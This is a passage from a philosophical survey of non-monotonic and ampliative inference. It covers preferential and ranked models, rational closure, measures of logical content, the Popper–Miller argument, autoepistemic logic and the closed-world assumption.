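Unlike default logic, this approach needs no separate priority for the rule about penguins. In any ordering where birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, Tweety is not a penguin in any of the most normal bird worlds. If Tweety were a penguin in one of them, that world would also be one of the most normal penguin worlds, since all penguins are birds, and Tweety would not fly in it. But Tweety flies in all the most normal bird worlds. So "Tweety is not a penguin" follows from "Tweety is a bird", and if we learn that Tweety is a penguin, we have to consider less normal worlds, where the rule about penguins holds.

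Not every preferential model has ranks. The general definition requires only a partial order, in which two worlds may be incomparable, meaning that neither is more normal than the other and they aren't equally normal. It also requires that every world in which a premise is true is either one of the most normal such worlds or less normal than one of them. Otherwise there could be an endless series of more and more normal worlds, with no most normal ones.

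### Properties that can replace monotony

Kraus and colleagues observed that researchers had nearly always described non-monotonic reasoning by the property it lacks. They looked for properties it should have. Write A ⇝ B for "B follows from A" in a relation that may be non-monotonic, and read it as "if A, then normally B". Four of the properties are:

- **Cut:** if A ⇝ B, and (A and B) ⇝ C, then A ⇝ C.
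- **Cautious monotony:** if A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C, then (A and B) ⇝ C.
- **Disjunctive rationality:** if (A or B) ⇝ C, then A ⇝ C or B ⇝ C.
- **Rational monotony:** if A ⇝ C, and A ⇝ not-B does not hold, then (A and B) ⇝ C.

The last three are restricted forms of monotony. Cut instead limits what a reasoner can gain from an added premise.

Kraus and colleagues illustrate cut and cautious monotony with a racehorse called Fireball. Suppose you expect rain tonight, and you think that if it rains, Fireball will normally win tomorrow. By cut, you should expect Fireball to win. Suppose instead that you expect both rain and a win for Fireball. By cautious monotony, you should still expect the win after hearing that it has rained. When both properties hold, adding one of your conclusions to your premises doesn't change what you can conclude.

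Plausible definitions of consequence can lack these properties. For example, let A ⇝ B mean that the probability of B given A is above one half. Suppose that three out of four vegans are environmentalists, and that only two of the four, both environmentalists, avoid palm oil. Then most vegans are environmentalists, and most vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil, but only half of all vegans avoid it, so cut fails. Cautious monotony fails if, out of five vegans, three are environmentalists and three avoid palm oil, but only one belongs to both groups. Most vegans are then environmentalists, and most avoid palm oil, but only a third of the vegan environmentalists avoid it. Both properties can still fail with any higher threshold below 1.

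Skeptical default logic also lacks cautious monotony, even when all the defaults are normal. Suppose there are no facts and two rules. The first rule lets you presume that Ann is in the office. The second lets you presume that Ann isn't in if Ann or Bob is. The only extension contains "Ann is in", and therefore also "Ann or Bob is in". The second rule can't apply, because its prerequisite follows only from Ann's being in, which its conclusion contradicts. Now suppose a skeptic is told that Ann or Bob is in, which she already believed. The prerequisite no longer depends on Ann's being in, so there is a second extension, in which Ann is out and Bob is in, and the skeptic stops believing that Ann is in.

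Kraus and colleagues proved that preferential models define exactly the consequence relations that satisfy cut, cautious monotony and four other properties. One of the four is that whatever follows from A and also from B follows from "A or B".

Non-monotonic logics do not always satisfy disjunctive rationality. If you expect a party to be great given that Peter or Cathy comes, it seems you should expect this given that Peter comes, or expect it given that Cathy comes. Kraus and colleagues show that McCarthy's circumscription can violate this principle. To adapt their example, suppose a program assumes that as few packages as possible are fragile, while leaving open which ones have red labels. It concludes that a certain package is not fragile. It withdraws this conclusion if we tell it that the package has a red label if and only if it is fragile, since the label may be red. It also withdraws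 the conclusion if we tell it instead that the package either has a red label or is fragile, but not both, since there may be no red label. One of these two statements must be true, so the program accepts a conclusion that it would withdraw whichever one we told it.

Under rational monotony, new information can remove a conclusion only if you expected that information to be false. If you expect a great party but would stop expecting it on hearing that Peter is coming, you must have expected Peter to stay away. The Tweety example meets this condition, because "Tweety is not a penguin" followed from "Tweety is a bird".

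### Stalnaker's composers

Rational monotony is more controversial than cautious monotony. *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* (Strasser and Antonelli 2019) presents a case in which you believe that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. Then you learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. You could have been wrong about either, so you suspend judgment about both. Nothing you have learned concerns Satie, so you still believe he was French. You have no view on whether Verdi and Satie were compatriots, since Verdi may have been French.

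Next you learn that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This is consistent with what you already believed, so by rational monotony you should still believe that Satie was French. But you now know only that all three composers had the same nationality, which might have been Italian. Stalnaker concludes that you should suspend judgment about Satie too.

A defender of rational monotony could reply that if all three were French, you were wrong about one composer, and if all three were Italian, you were wrong about two. One mistake is more likely than two, so you should still think that Satie was French. This reply assumes that you can compare the possibilities by counting mistakes, which someone with much better evidence about Verdi than about the other two might not accept.

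The case depends on three possibilities:

- Only Verdi's nationality was different from what you thought.
- Only Bizet's was.
- Both Bizet's and Satie's were.

Suppose you assume by default that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. Consider three possibilities: all three were French, only Satie was French, or all three were Italian. The second is more normal than the third because it departs from the defaults only about Bizet, while the third departs from them about both Bizet and Satie. The first departs from them only about Verdi, so it can't be compared with either of the others unless we count departures. After you learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, the first two possibilities are the most normal, and Satie is French in both, so you conclude that he was French. Learning that Verdi and Satie were also compatriots rules out the second. No remaining possibility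 is more normal than the third, so you have to consider it too, and you can no longer conclude that Satie was French.

This can't happen if every world has a rank. If the first possibility is at least as normal as the second, it is also more normal than the third, and Satie remains French. If it is less normal than the second, you would already have concluded that only Bizet's nationality was different, so learning that Verdi and Satie were compatriots would have surprised you. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, proved more generally that ranked models define exactly the preferential relations that satisfy rational monotony. They also give a model, due to the logician David Makinson, with three states arranged like the possibilities above. It satisfies disjunctive rationality but not rational monotony, so rational monotony is strictly stronger.

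### Degrees of non-monotonicity

Being non-monotonic is not itself a matter of degree, since a single lost conclusion is enough. But relations differ in what kind of premise can remove a conclusion:

- In skeptical default logic, even a premise that the reasoner had already concluded can do so.
- If a relation satisfies cautious monotony, only a premise that she had not already concluded can.
- If it also satisfies rational monotony, only a premise whose negation she had concluded can.
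- If it is monotonic, no premise can.

In this sense, a logic can be more or less non-monotonic. For preferential relations, disjunctive rationality is stronger than cautious monotony and weaker than rational monotony, but it doesn't correspond to a simple condition on the added premise.

Not every non-monotonic logic has a place on this scale. Contraposition is the principle that if A ⇝ B, then not-B ⇝ not-A. Kraus and colleagues rejected it because it restores monotony when combined with two rules that nearly everyone accepted: logically equivalent premises have the same consequences, and anything entailed by a consequence is also a consequence. Suppose A ⇝ C. By contraposition, not-C ⇝ not-A. Since "not-A" entails "not both A and B", we get not-C ⇝ not-(A and B). Contraposing again gives (A and B) ⇝ C for any B.

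Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, nevertheless developed a theory of non-monotonic consequence with contraposition as a basic principle. By the argument just given, their theory must give up at least one of the other two rules. Since it has contraposition, which preferential logics lack, but loses a rule that they keep, neither kind of logic is simply closer to classical logic. Researchers also disagree about which properties a good theory should keep. Rott (2004), in *A counterexample to six fundamental principles of belief formation*, argues that common-sense reasoning violates several of the most widely accepted ones.

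Two consequence relations can also have all the same properties while one loses more conclusions than the other. Suppose that birds normally fly and normally have wings, that penguins are birds that normally don't fly, and that Tweety is a penguin. Rational monotony doesn't settle whether Tweety has wings, because we normally expect a bird not to be a penguin. If we give rank 1 to every world that breaks any of the generalizations about birds but respects the one about penguins, wingless penguins are as normal as winged ones, and we can't conclude that Tweety has wings. This is known as the drowning problem. Daniel Lehmann's lexicographic closure instead takes account of how many generalizations each world breaks. A flightless penguin with wings breaks only "birds fly", while one without wings also breaks "birds have wings", so we can still conclude that Tweety has wings. Both methods satisfy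 rational monotony.

### Monotonic in facts, rules or conditionals

The premises we added to the Tweety examples were facts. People who maintain a reasoning system also add general rules, and a system can be monotonic under one kind of addition but not the other.

For default rules, the relevant property is semi-monotonicity. Delgrande and Schaub, in *Expressing Default Logic Variants in Default Logic*, call a default logic semi-monotonic if adding default rules can enlarge extensions or add new ones but never eliminates any. Default logic in general lacks this property, though default theories with only normal defaults have it.

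For example, suppose your only rule is that you conclude you will make your meeting if it is consistent to assume that the train is on time. With no other information, the only extension contains "you will make your meeting". Now add a second rule, without changing any facts, that you conclude the train is late if it is consistent to assume that it is snowing. Nothing rules out snow, so the new rule applies and blocks the old one. The only extension now contains "the train is late" and nothing about making the meeting.

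Even with normal defaults, semi-monotonicity preserves extensions but not every conclusion drawn from them. Suppose we know that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, and our only default rule is that birds fly. There is one extension, and Tweety flies in it. If we add the default rule that penguins don't fly, that extension remains, but there is now a second one in which he doesn't fly. The credulous reasoner keeps all her old conclusions, but the skeptic has to give up "Tweety flies".

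Lehmann and Magidor studied a third case, in which the premises are themselves conditionals such as "birds normally fly". They call a set of these a conditional knowledge base and ask which further conditionals it entails. One answer is preferential entailment, under which a base entails a conditional if every preferential model of the base also satisfies the conditional. Like classical consequence, this relation is monotonic because adding a conditional to the base can only remove models.

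The conditionals themselves still behave non-monotonically. A base with "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally don't fly" entails "birds normally fly" but not "birds that are penguins normally fly". So adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin can remove a conclusion about Tweety, although adding a conditional to the base never removes a conditional that the base already entailed.

Lehmann and Magidor thought preferential entailment too weak. It doesn't let us infer from "birds normally fly" alone that green birds normally fly, because green birds are exceptional in some preferential models. They wanted a larger, "more monotonic" set of entailed conditionals, in which an irrelevant fact such as a bird's color wouldn't remove a conclusion. They proved that considering only ranked models doesn't enlarge the set, because any conditional true in all ranked models of a base is also true in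 all its preferential models.

They therefore proposed using one particular ranking, in which every world is as normal as the base allows. The result is the rational closure of the base, which exists for every finite base but not for some infinite ones. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) says that rational closure is commonly regarded as the basic form of entailment for such bases, and that bolder forms can build on it. Under rational closure, "birds normally fly" does yield "green birds normally fly", since nothing in the base makes green birds exceptional.

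Rational closure is not monotonic in the base. If the base contains only "birds normally fly", nothing makes penguins exceptional, so the world in which Tweety is a flying penguin has rank 0 and "penguins normally fly" is in the closure. If we add "penguins normally don't fly", we get the ranks in the table above, and "penguins normally fly" is no longer in the closure. Selecting the most normal ranking makes entailment between conditionals non-monotonic, just as selecting the most normal worlds makes consequence non-monotonic in preferential models.

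Rational closure does keep a property weaker than monotonicity. If we add to a base only conditionals that are already in its rational closure, the closure stays the same, so the counterparts of cut and cautious monotony hold for conditionals as well.

A method that guarantees rational monotony when we add facts, and leaves a base unchanged if it is already rational, can't be monotonic when we add conditionals. Call a set of conditionals rational if it satisfies rational monotony and the preferential rules. Suppose some method always produced a rational set, left rational bases unchanged, and was monotonic in the base. Take any base K and any rational set R that contains K. By monotony, the result for K must lie within the result for R, which is R itself. The result for K could then contain only conditionals that belong to every such R. By Lehmann and Magidor's theorem about ranked models,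 these are just the conditionals that K preferentially entails, and they don't always form a rational set, which contradicts the assumption that the method always produces one.

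## What makes an inference ampliative

We can decide whether an inference is ampliative just by comparing its conclusion with its premises. We don't have to consider what would happen if there were more information, as we do when deciding whether a conclusion is defeasible or a consequence relation is non-monotonic. Philosophers compare conclusions with premises in different ways, partly because the word "ampliative" originally described judgments rather than inferences.

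### From judgments to inferences

Immanuel Kant divided judgments into explicative and ampliative ones in the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (Kant 2004), first published in 1783. An explicative, or analytic, judgment only spells out what we already think in the concept of its subject. "All bodies are extended" is explicative because the concept of a body already includes taking up space. An ampliative, or synthetic, judgment adds something to the concept of its subject. "Some bodies are heavy" is ampliative because we can think of a body without thinking of weight.

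Proops (2005), in *Kant's Conception of Analytic Judgment*, argues that for Kant, explicative and ampliative judgments both increase our knowledge, but in different ways. An explicative judgment makes a concept clearer, while an ampliative one tells us something about the thing that we couldn't have learned just by understanding the concept. By 1791 Kant no longer counted "every body is a bodily thing" as analytic, because it doesn't make anything clearer. Proops also argues that Kant intended the distinction only for judgments with a subject and a predicate. If so, it doesn't cover "if it rains, the street gets wet", let alone a step from premises to a conclusion.

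In 1878 Peirce applied the distinction to inferences, dividing all reasoning into explicative reasoning, which is deductive, and ampliative reasoning, which he loosely called inductive. The premises of an explicative inference state an inexhaustible number of facts, and the conclusion restates some of them. For example, "Socrates was a man" implies that Socrates never turned into a tree and that nobody could put a finger through him. The conclusion of an ampliative inference states facts that the premises do not, as when someone who has seen the tide rise several times concludes that it will rise again.

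Peirce counted as deductive some inferences that people today call ampliative. Suppose 99 Cretans in 100 are liars, and you conclude that Epimenides, a Cretan, is a liar. Peirce called this deductive because we know that such reasoning leads to the truth 99 times in 100. If you instead generalize from a few lying Cretans to nearly all Cretans, you don't know how often such reasoning leads to the truth, only that sampling is a trustworthy method in the long run. Douven's argument that Louise, a Flemish student, probably speaks two languages has the same form as the argument about Epimenides, but Douven calls it ampliative.

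The disagreement partly depends on what the conclusion is. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, points out that if a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, it follows deductively that the probability of three tosses all landing heads is 1/8. He considers updating a probability by Bayes' theorem deductive too, since it only calculates new probabilities from old ones. A reasoner goes beyond deduction when she accepts a statement that could be false, such as "the three tosses will not all land heads", and starts to use it as a premise. Similarly, suitable premises may entail "Epimenides is very probably a liar" without entailing "Epimenides is a liar".

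### Three definitions

People now use "ampliative" in at least three senses:

- **Entailment:** the premises do not entail the conclusion.
- **Content:** the conclusion adds content to the premises.
- **Novelty:** the conclusion is new to the reasoner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-monotonic logic uses the entailment definition.

Whether an inference is ampliative doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is new to the person drawing it. A student who works through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may be astonished by the result, although the axioms entail it. And someone who has watched it rain all morning could infer from the wet street that it has rained. The wet street doesn't entail this, since a street cleaner could have been at work, but she learns nothing from the inference. A conclusion can also be new to one person and familiar to another,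 and it stops being new to someone once she has drawn it.

On the content definition, an inference is ampliative if its conclusion adds content to the premises, even if the conclusion has less content in total than they do. For example, the inference from "Ann has a dog and a cat" to "Ann's neighbor Bob has a dog" is ampliative. The conclusion has less content than the premise, but the premise doesn't settle whether Bob has a dog.

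To measure how much a conclusion adds to its premises, we need a definition of content. *Logical Content and Its Malcontents* (Miller 2023) describes two standard ones. A statement's content can be the set of all its logical consequences or the set of models in which it is false. Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed the second definition in the early 1950s. Under both definitions, one statement's content includes another's exactly when the first statement entails the second. The second definition is easier to quantify, because we can count the possibilities that a statement rules out.

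### Measuring what a conclusion adds

Suppose that only two facts matter, whether it is raining (p) and whether it is windy (q). There are then four possible worlds, and we give each a weight of 1/4. Let m(A) be the total weight of the worlds in which A is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined two measures of the content of A:

- cont(A) = 1 − m(A), the total weight of the worlds that A rules out.
- inf(A) = log₂(1/m(A)), the number of bits of information in A. Each bit halves the weight of the worlds that are left.

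| Statement | Worlds left | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| p or q | 3 | 1/4 | 0.42 bits |
| p | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| q | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| p and q | 1 | 3/4 | 2 bits |

The information that a conclusion C adds to premises P is inf(P and C) − inf(P). Inferring "p or q" from p adds nothing, because "p or q" is true in every world where p is true. Inferring "p and q" from p adds one bit, because it reduces the two worlds where p is true to one. Inferring q alone from p also adds one bit, although q has no more content than p.

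If every world has nonzero weight, a conclusion adds zero bits exactly when the premises entail it, so the content and entailment definitions classify every inference the same way. They can disagree when there are infinitely many worlds. For example, if a pointer stops at a random place on a dial, the probability that it won't stop exactly at the top is 1. Concluding that it won't stop there adds zero bits, but the premises don't entail it.

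Under the content measure, unlike the entailment definition, ampliativity also comes in degrees. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the conclusion that your ticket will lose adds about 1.4 millionths of a bit, and the conclusion that it will win adds about 20 bits. In general, if we use the same weights to measure content and probability, a conclusion that adds n bits has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ given the premises, so more ampliative conclusions are less probable.

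These degrees depend on the weights. Suppose there are ten swans, each white or black, and you have seen nine, all white. If all 1,024 arrangements of colors have equal weight, the conclusion that the tenth swan is white adds one bit, just as it would have before you saw any swans. Peirce had already objected that if all arrangements are equally probable, reasoning from past to future experience is worthless.

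Carnap later studied a weighting that avoids this. It gives equal weight to each possible number of white swans, from none to ten, and divides that weight among the arrangements with that number. The arrangement in which all ten are white then has a weight of 1/11. The arrangement in which only the tenth is black has a weight of 1/110, because it shares its 1/11 with nine others. After you see nine white swans, the tenth has a probability of 10/11 of being white, so concluding that it is white adds only about 0.14 bits. Peirce rejected this kind of weighting too, arguing that there are countless ways of listing the possibilities and they give different results. The inference is ampliative under both weightings, but to very different degrees.

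A reasoner can also choose how far to go beyond the evidence. Kyburg mentions a rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi that takes account of a hypothesis's probability, its content and an "index of caution" between 0 and 1. Despite the name, a higher index means less caution. A detective might have three suspects for a theft, with probabilities of .7, .2 and .1. In this simple case, the rule eliminates any suspect whose probability is below the index multiplied by 1/3. If the index is 1, she eliminates two suspects and concludes that the first did it. If it is .5, she eliminates only the third and concludes that one of the other two did it. If we measure content by weighting the suspects equally, the bolder conclusion adds 1.58 bits and the safer one .58.

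### Can a deduction be ampliative?

Kant held that arithmetic is ampliative even though its truths are necessary. In his view, the concept of the sum of 7 and 5 contains only the idea of combining the two numbers into one, not the idea of 12. To find out that the sum is 12, we have to go beyond the concept, for example by counting on five fingers. He thought larger numbers make this more obvious. You won't find 14,163 in the concept of "the sum of 4,817 and 9,346" without calculating, however long you think about what it means.

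When Kant called mathematics ampliative, he was classifying judgments rather than inferences. He accepted that mathematicians' inferences follow the principle of contradiction, but he denied that this makes their theorems analytic, because mathematicians deduce synthetic theorems from other synthetic propositions. A theorem can therefore be ampliative even if the step that leads to it is not. Kant also meant something different by "content" than Carnap and Bar-Hillel did. On their measure, 7 + 5 = 12 has no content, since it is true in every possible world.

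If a valid inference adds nothing to its premises, even when it proves the hardest theorem, it is not obvious how a proof could surprise anyone or why mathematicians need to spend years looking for one. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the "scandal of deduction" in the early 1970s and answered it by distinguishing two kinds of information.

Hintikka considered descriptions of what kinds of individuals a world contains and how they are related. Each description has a limited depth, which is roughly the number of individuals considered together. Some descriptions are inconsistent in ways that can be detected only at greater depths. Surface information is measured using every description that is not visibly inconsistent at a given depth, while depth information is measured using only the consistent ones.

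Suppose your premises leave open four descriptions of equal weight, none visibly inconsistent, and your conclusion is true in two of them. The conclusion then adds one bit of surface information. If a longer analysis shows that the other two descriptions are inconsistent, the premises entailed the conclusion all along, and it adds no depth information. A mechanical search will eventually find any inconsistent description, but no procedure can always confirm that a description is consistent or that a conclusion does not follow.

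A proof in geometry can introduce individuals that the theorem doesn't mention. To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, for example, we usually draw a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. Hintikka thought that steps which introduce new individuals, such as this line, are close to what Kant meant by synthetic reasoning in mathematics. Peirce had made a similar distinction between deductions that use only what is already under consideration and those that require something more.

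Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi replied in 2009 that Hintikka had not resolved the scandal of deduction. By his method, deductions that use only words like "and", "or", "not" and "if" yield no surface information, because they do not introduce new individuals. But these deductions can be very hard. A truth table for 30 simple sentences has more than a billion rows, and no known method is fast for every problem of this kind.

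Their alternative is to measure how much a reasoner has to suppose along the way. A well-known puzzle illustrates this. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though many people say there isn't enough information. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

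To solve the puzzle, you have to assume that Anne is married, and then that she isn't, although the premises don't tell you which is true. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions virtual information. They define the depth of a deduction as how many of these assumptions it nests inside one another. The puzzle has a depth of one. Inferring q from "p or q" and "not p" has a depth of zero, because you use only information you already have. They regard only deductions of depth zero as uninformative. For any fixed limit on depth, a computer can determine in a manageable time whether a conclusion can be reached within that limit, but the time grows steeply as the limit rises.

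Their measure assigns degrees of difficulty to deductions, which helps to explain why a proof can tell us something new. But it doesn't make any deduction ampliative in the content sense, because however hard a deduction is, there is no possible world in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. A deduction can be ampliative only on the novelty definition.

Miller goes further and denies that deduction advances knowledge at all. Danny Frederick had objected that Newton's theory entails the falsity of Einstein's, which Newton couldn't have known. Miller replies that if we state both theories in a common mathematical language, someone could have discovered the entailment before Einstein. He compares a theory's content to a country, and the content available to us to the part of the country an explorer can reach.

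Timothy Williamson argues that if logic is uninformative, it should also be uninformative to learn from Andrew Wiles's proof that the axioms of mathematics imply Fermat's Last Theorem. Miller answers with Popper's notion of objective knowledge, which includes the consequences of our theories even if nobody has thought of them. One can agree with Miller that the proof added no content to the axioms without using "knowledge" in this sense. In the ordinary sense, mathematicians knew more after the proof than before.

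### Popper and Miller's argument

If deduction never adds content, we need another kind of inference to go beyond our evidence. Karl Popper argued for decades that evidence can't support such inferences. *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (Popper and Miller 1983) offers a proof in support of this view.

The proof concerns the common view that evidence e supports a hypothesis h if e raises the probability of h, and that the amount of support is P(h given e) − P(h). For example, let h be "the fair die landed on six" and e be "the fair die landed on an even number". Learning e raises the probability of h from 1/6 to 1/3.

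Popper and Miller split h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not-e", which together are equivalent to h:

| Statement | True if the number is | Before learning e | After learning e | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| h or e | 2, 4 or 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| h or not-e | 1, 3, 5 or 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The changes for the two parts always add up to the change for h. The part "h or e" follows from the evidence e. Popper and Miller regarded "h or not-e" as all of h that goes beyond the evidence. It is the weakest statement that yields h when combined with e, and the only consequences it shares with e are logical truths. Its probability changes by −(1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h given e)), here −1/2 × 2/3 = −1/3. This change is negative unless e was already certain or e makes h certain. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis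 that goes beyond it, and that all probabilistic support is "purely deductive".

The evidence e rules out 1, 3 and 5, and the statement "six or not even" is true for all three. Learning e therefore removes only cases in which the statement was true, so its probability falls. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* makes this point in general terms. A statement that is deductively independent of e, in Popper and Miller's sense, must follow from not-e, so e cannot raise its probability. Popper and Miller's result should therefore not surprise us.

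Most critics reject the claim that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that most consequences of h follow only from the two parts together. For example, "six" entails "the number is greater than three". This goes beyond the evidence "even", since the number could be 2. But learning that the number is even raises the probability that it is greater than three from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, on Carnap's weighting, seeing nine white swans raises the probability that the tenth is white from 1/2 to 10/11, although nobody has seen the tenth.

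Popper and Miller did not dispute examples like these, but replied that such conclusions still share consequences with the evidence. "Greater than three" and "even" both entail "even or greater than three", so in their terms the support for "greater than three" is deductively contaminated. Intellectual Mathematics objects that this reply changes the subject, since the critics were disputing Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence. Popper and Miller's demand is also much stricter than the definition of an ampliative inference, which requires only that the premises not entail the conclusion, however many consequences they share.

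J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman split the support differently and reached the opposite conclusion. If h is "greater than three", we can divide it into the cases "greater than three and even" and "greater than three and odd". Learning that the number is even raises the probability of the first case from 1/3 to 2/3, although the evidence doesn't entail it. *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's "Disproof" of Probabilistic Induction* replies that these cases are not parts of h, because they entail h rather than follow from it.

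A statement that follows from h may still not be part of h's content. Gemes (1994), in *A New Theory of Content I*, notes that if every consequence counts, any two unrelated statements p and q share the content "p or q", so relativity theory shares content with any crackpot theory. On his account, a consequence of h is not part of h's content if h has a stronger consequence that uses only the same simple sentences. A consequence needs to pass this test in only one of its logically equivalent forms. "Six or not even" fails because "six" is stronger and uses no new simple sentences. On this account, evidence can support every part of a hypothesis without entailing the hypothesis.

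Miller defends the usual notion of content. "Six or not even" is equivalent to "if the number is even, it is six", and someone who asserts that the number is six also seems to assert that it is six if it is even. He adds that theories built on restrictions like Gemes's mostly ignore their dependence on language. For example, "it is raining and windy" is equivalent to "it is raining, and it is raining if and only if it is windy". Gemes's test excludes "it is raining if and only if it is windy" from the content of "it is raining and windy" in our language, but would include it in a language that had a simple sentence for it. But Miller's defense shows at most that "h or not-e" is one part of h. The examples of the die and the swans show that other parts of h also go beyond the evidence.

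Calling the rest of the support deductive also creates a problem. The philosopher Donald Gillies, who defended the argument, treated the rise in the probability of "h or e" as purely deductive support. But suppose the hypothesis is "five" and we learn that the number is even. This raises the probability of "five or even" from 2/3 to 1, so on Gillies's reading the evidence would give deductive support to "five", even though it refutes it.

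Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, compares two people who assign different probabilities to the same statements. Learning e raises the probability of h from .5 to .6 for the first person and lowers it from .7 to .6 for the second. The probability of "h or not-e" falls by .2 for both. The difference comes entirely from "h or e", which rises by .3 for the first person and .1 for the second. Deductive relations are the same for both people, so this difference can't be purely deductive, even though e entails "h or e".

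Popper and Miller's choice of "h or not-e" makes more sense if we define a statement's content as the possibilities it excludes. "Even" excludes 1, 3 and 5. "Six" also excludes 2 and 4, and those two are exactly the numbers that "six or not even" excludes, so in this sense "six or not even" captures what "six" adds to "even". The evidence also gives us no reason to prefer 6 to 2 or 4, since all three were equally probable before and still are.

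The same is true whenever someone updates by Bayes' theorem, because the possibilities that remain keep their relative weights. After nine white swans, only two arrangements remain, and on Carnap's weighting the one with a white tenth swan is ten times as probable as the other, just as it was before anyone had seen a swan. If all arrangements had equal weight, the same evidence would leave the probability of a white tenth swan at 1/2.

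## Why adding a premise can remove a conclusion

The definition of non-monotonicity doesn't specify why an added premise removes a conclusion. In the Tweety example, the conclusion disappears because the evidence for it was inconclusive, and it is both ampliative and defeasible. But conclusions can also disappear because the premises are about what the reasoner knows, because they contradict one another, or because a logic requires every premise to contribute to the conclusion. In these cases, the conclusion may not be both ampliative and defeasible.

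### Knowing that you would know

If you believe that you have no older brother, you probably inferred it rather than heard it from someone. You would know about an older brother if you had one, and you don't know of any. The computer scientist Robert Moore used this example in the early 1980s, and *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) includes it in a list of seven uses of non-monotonic reasoning.

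Someone might conclude "I have no older brother" from the premises "if I had an older brother, I would know of him" and "I know of no older brother". Moore contrasted this with the reasoning of an MIT graduate who believes that most MIT graduates are eldest sons and concludes that he is probably one too. Adding the premise "Max is my older brother" would remove the conclusion in both cases, but the original premises entail the conclusion only in the first.

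Moore called reasoning about one's own knowledge or beliefs autoepistemic. He argued that default reasoning is non-monotonic because it is defeasible, and that autoepistemic reasoning is non-monotonic because it is indexical, a point he credited to Stalnaker. An indexical expression's meaning depends on context, so "I am hungry" can be true when you say it and false when I do. Similarly, "I know of no older brother" is about a particular body of knowledge, and adding a premise changes that knowledge.

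Moore's autoepistemic logic makes this precise. Write B for "I have an older brother" and LB for "I believe that I have an older brother". To test a set of beliefs T:

1. Start with the premises.
2. Add LP for every sentence P in T, and "not LP" for every sentence P that is not in T.
3. Add whatever classical logic derives from all of these.

T passes if the result is exactly T. Suppose the only premise is "if B, then LB". If T doesn't contain B, step 2 adds "not LB", and step 3 then derives "not B". A consistent set that contains B fails, because step 2 adds LB, and B doesn't follow from LB and the premise. So the only set that passes contains "not B", which means "I have no older brother". If we add B as a second premise, every set that passes must contain B, and "not B" is no longer a conclusion.

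Every derivation in this example is classical. The non-monotonicity comes entirely from step 2, which supplies "not LB" because of what T lacks.

### Whether a newly discovered brother defeats anything

Suppose your aunt tells you that your parents had a son before you were born and gave him up for adoption. You believe her and withdraw your conclusion that you have no brother. Moore denied that purely autoepistemic reasoning like this is defeasible, even though it can look that way, and Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński explain why in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*. Unlike a defeasible inference, this one can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If you had a brother and didn't know about him, your premise that you would have known was false. Your aunt refuted that premise, as Jan refuted one when he said that John was in Amsterdam.

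The reply to the objection works, provided that we compare what the premises meant and not just how they were worded. In Moore's logic, "if B, then LB" is consistent with the new premise B. Once you learn from your aunt that you have an older brother, the sentence "if I had an older brother, I would know of him" is true, so the premise survives in wording while the conclusion doesn't. But the sentence has changed its meaning, since "know" now refers to what you know after the conversation. In its original meaning, it was false all along, because you had a brother you didn't know of.

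It works only relative to those premises, though. You presumably thought you would know about a brother because parents usually tell their children about siblings. If your premises are instead that generalization and the fact that your parents never mentioned a sibling, your aunt's news leaves both premises true, and your conclusion is defeasible after all. Moore allowed for mixed cases like this. Someone who believes she knows about most flightless birds, but not all, can conclude defeasibly that an unfamiliar bird flies. Her conclusion is defeasible because of the word "most", not because she is reasoning about her own knowledge.

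### Databases and conventions

If a computer program can't prove a simple positive statement, such as that a certain flight connects Vancouver with Toulouse, it often assumes that the statement is false. Reiter (1977) called this the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases*.

In one of his examples, a database covers four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). It records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B and that c teaches C. If we ask which teachers don't teach B, classical logic gives us no names, because the absence of a record proves nothing. The closed-world assumption gives the expected answer, c and d. Without it, someone would have to enter the eight facts about who doesn't teach whom, and most databases would need far too many such entries.

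If a clerk adds the fact that c teaches B, the program no longer concludes that c doesn't. Reiter emphasized that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. Once we state this as a premise, the case resembles the one about the brother. If the database contains every teaching assignment and has no record of c teaching B, it follows that c doesn't teach B. A new record may show that the database was incomplete. Or c may have started teaching B today, in which case the conclusion was true yesterday.

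The closed-world assumption can also turn consistent information into a contradiction. Suppose a register contains only the statement that Ann or Bob has the spare key. The program can't prove that Ann has it, so it concludes that she doesn't, and it concludes the same about Bob. Together these conclusions contradict the register. Reiter proved that this can't happen with a consistent Horn database, in which no entry offers a choice between positive statements.

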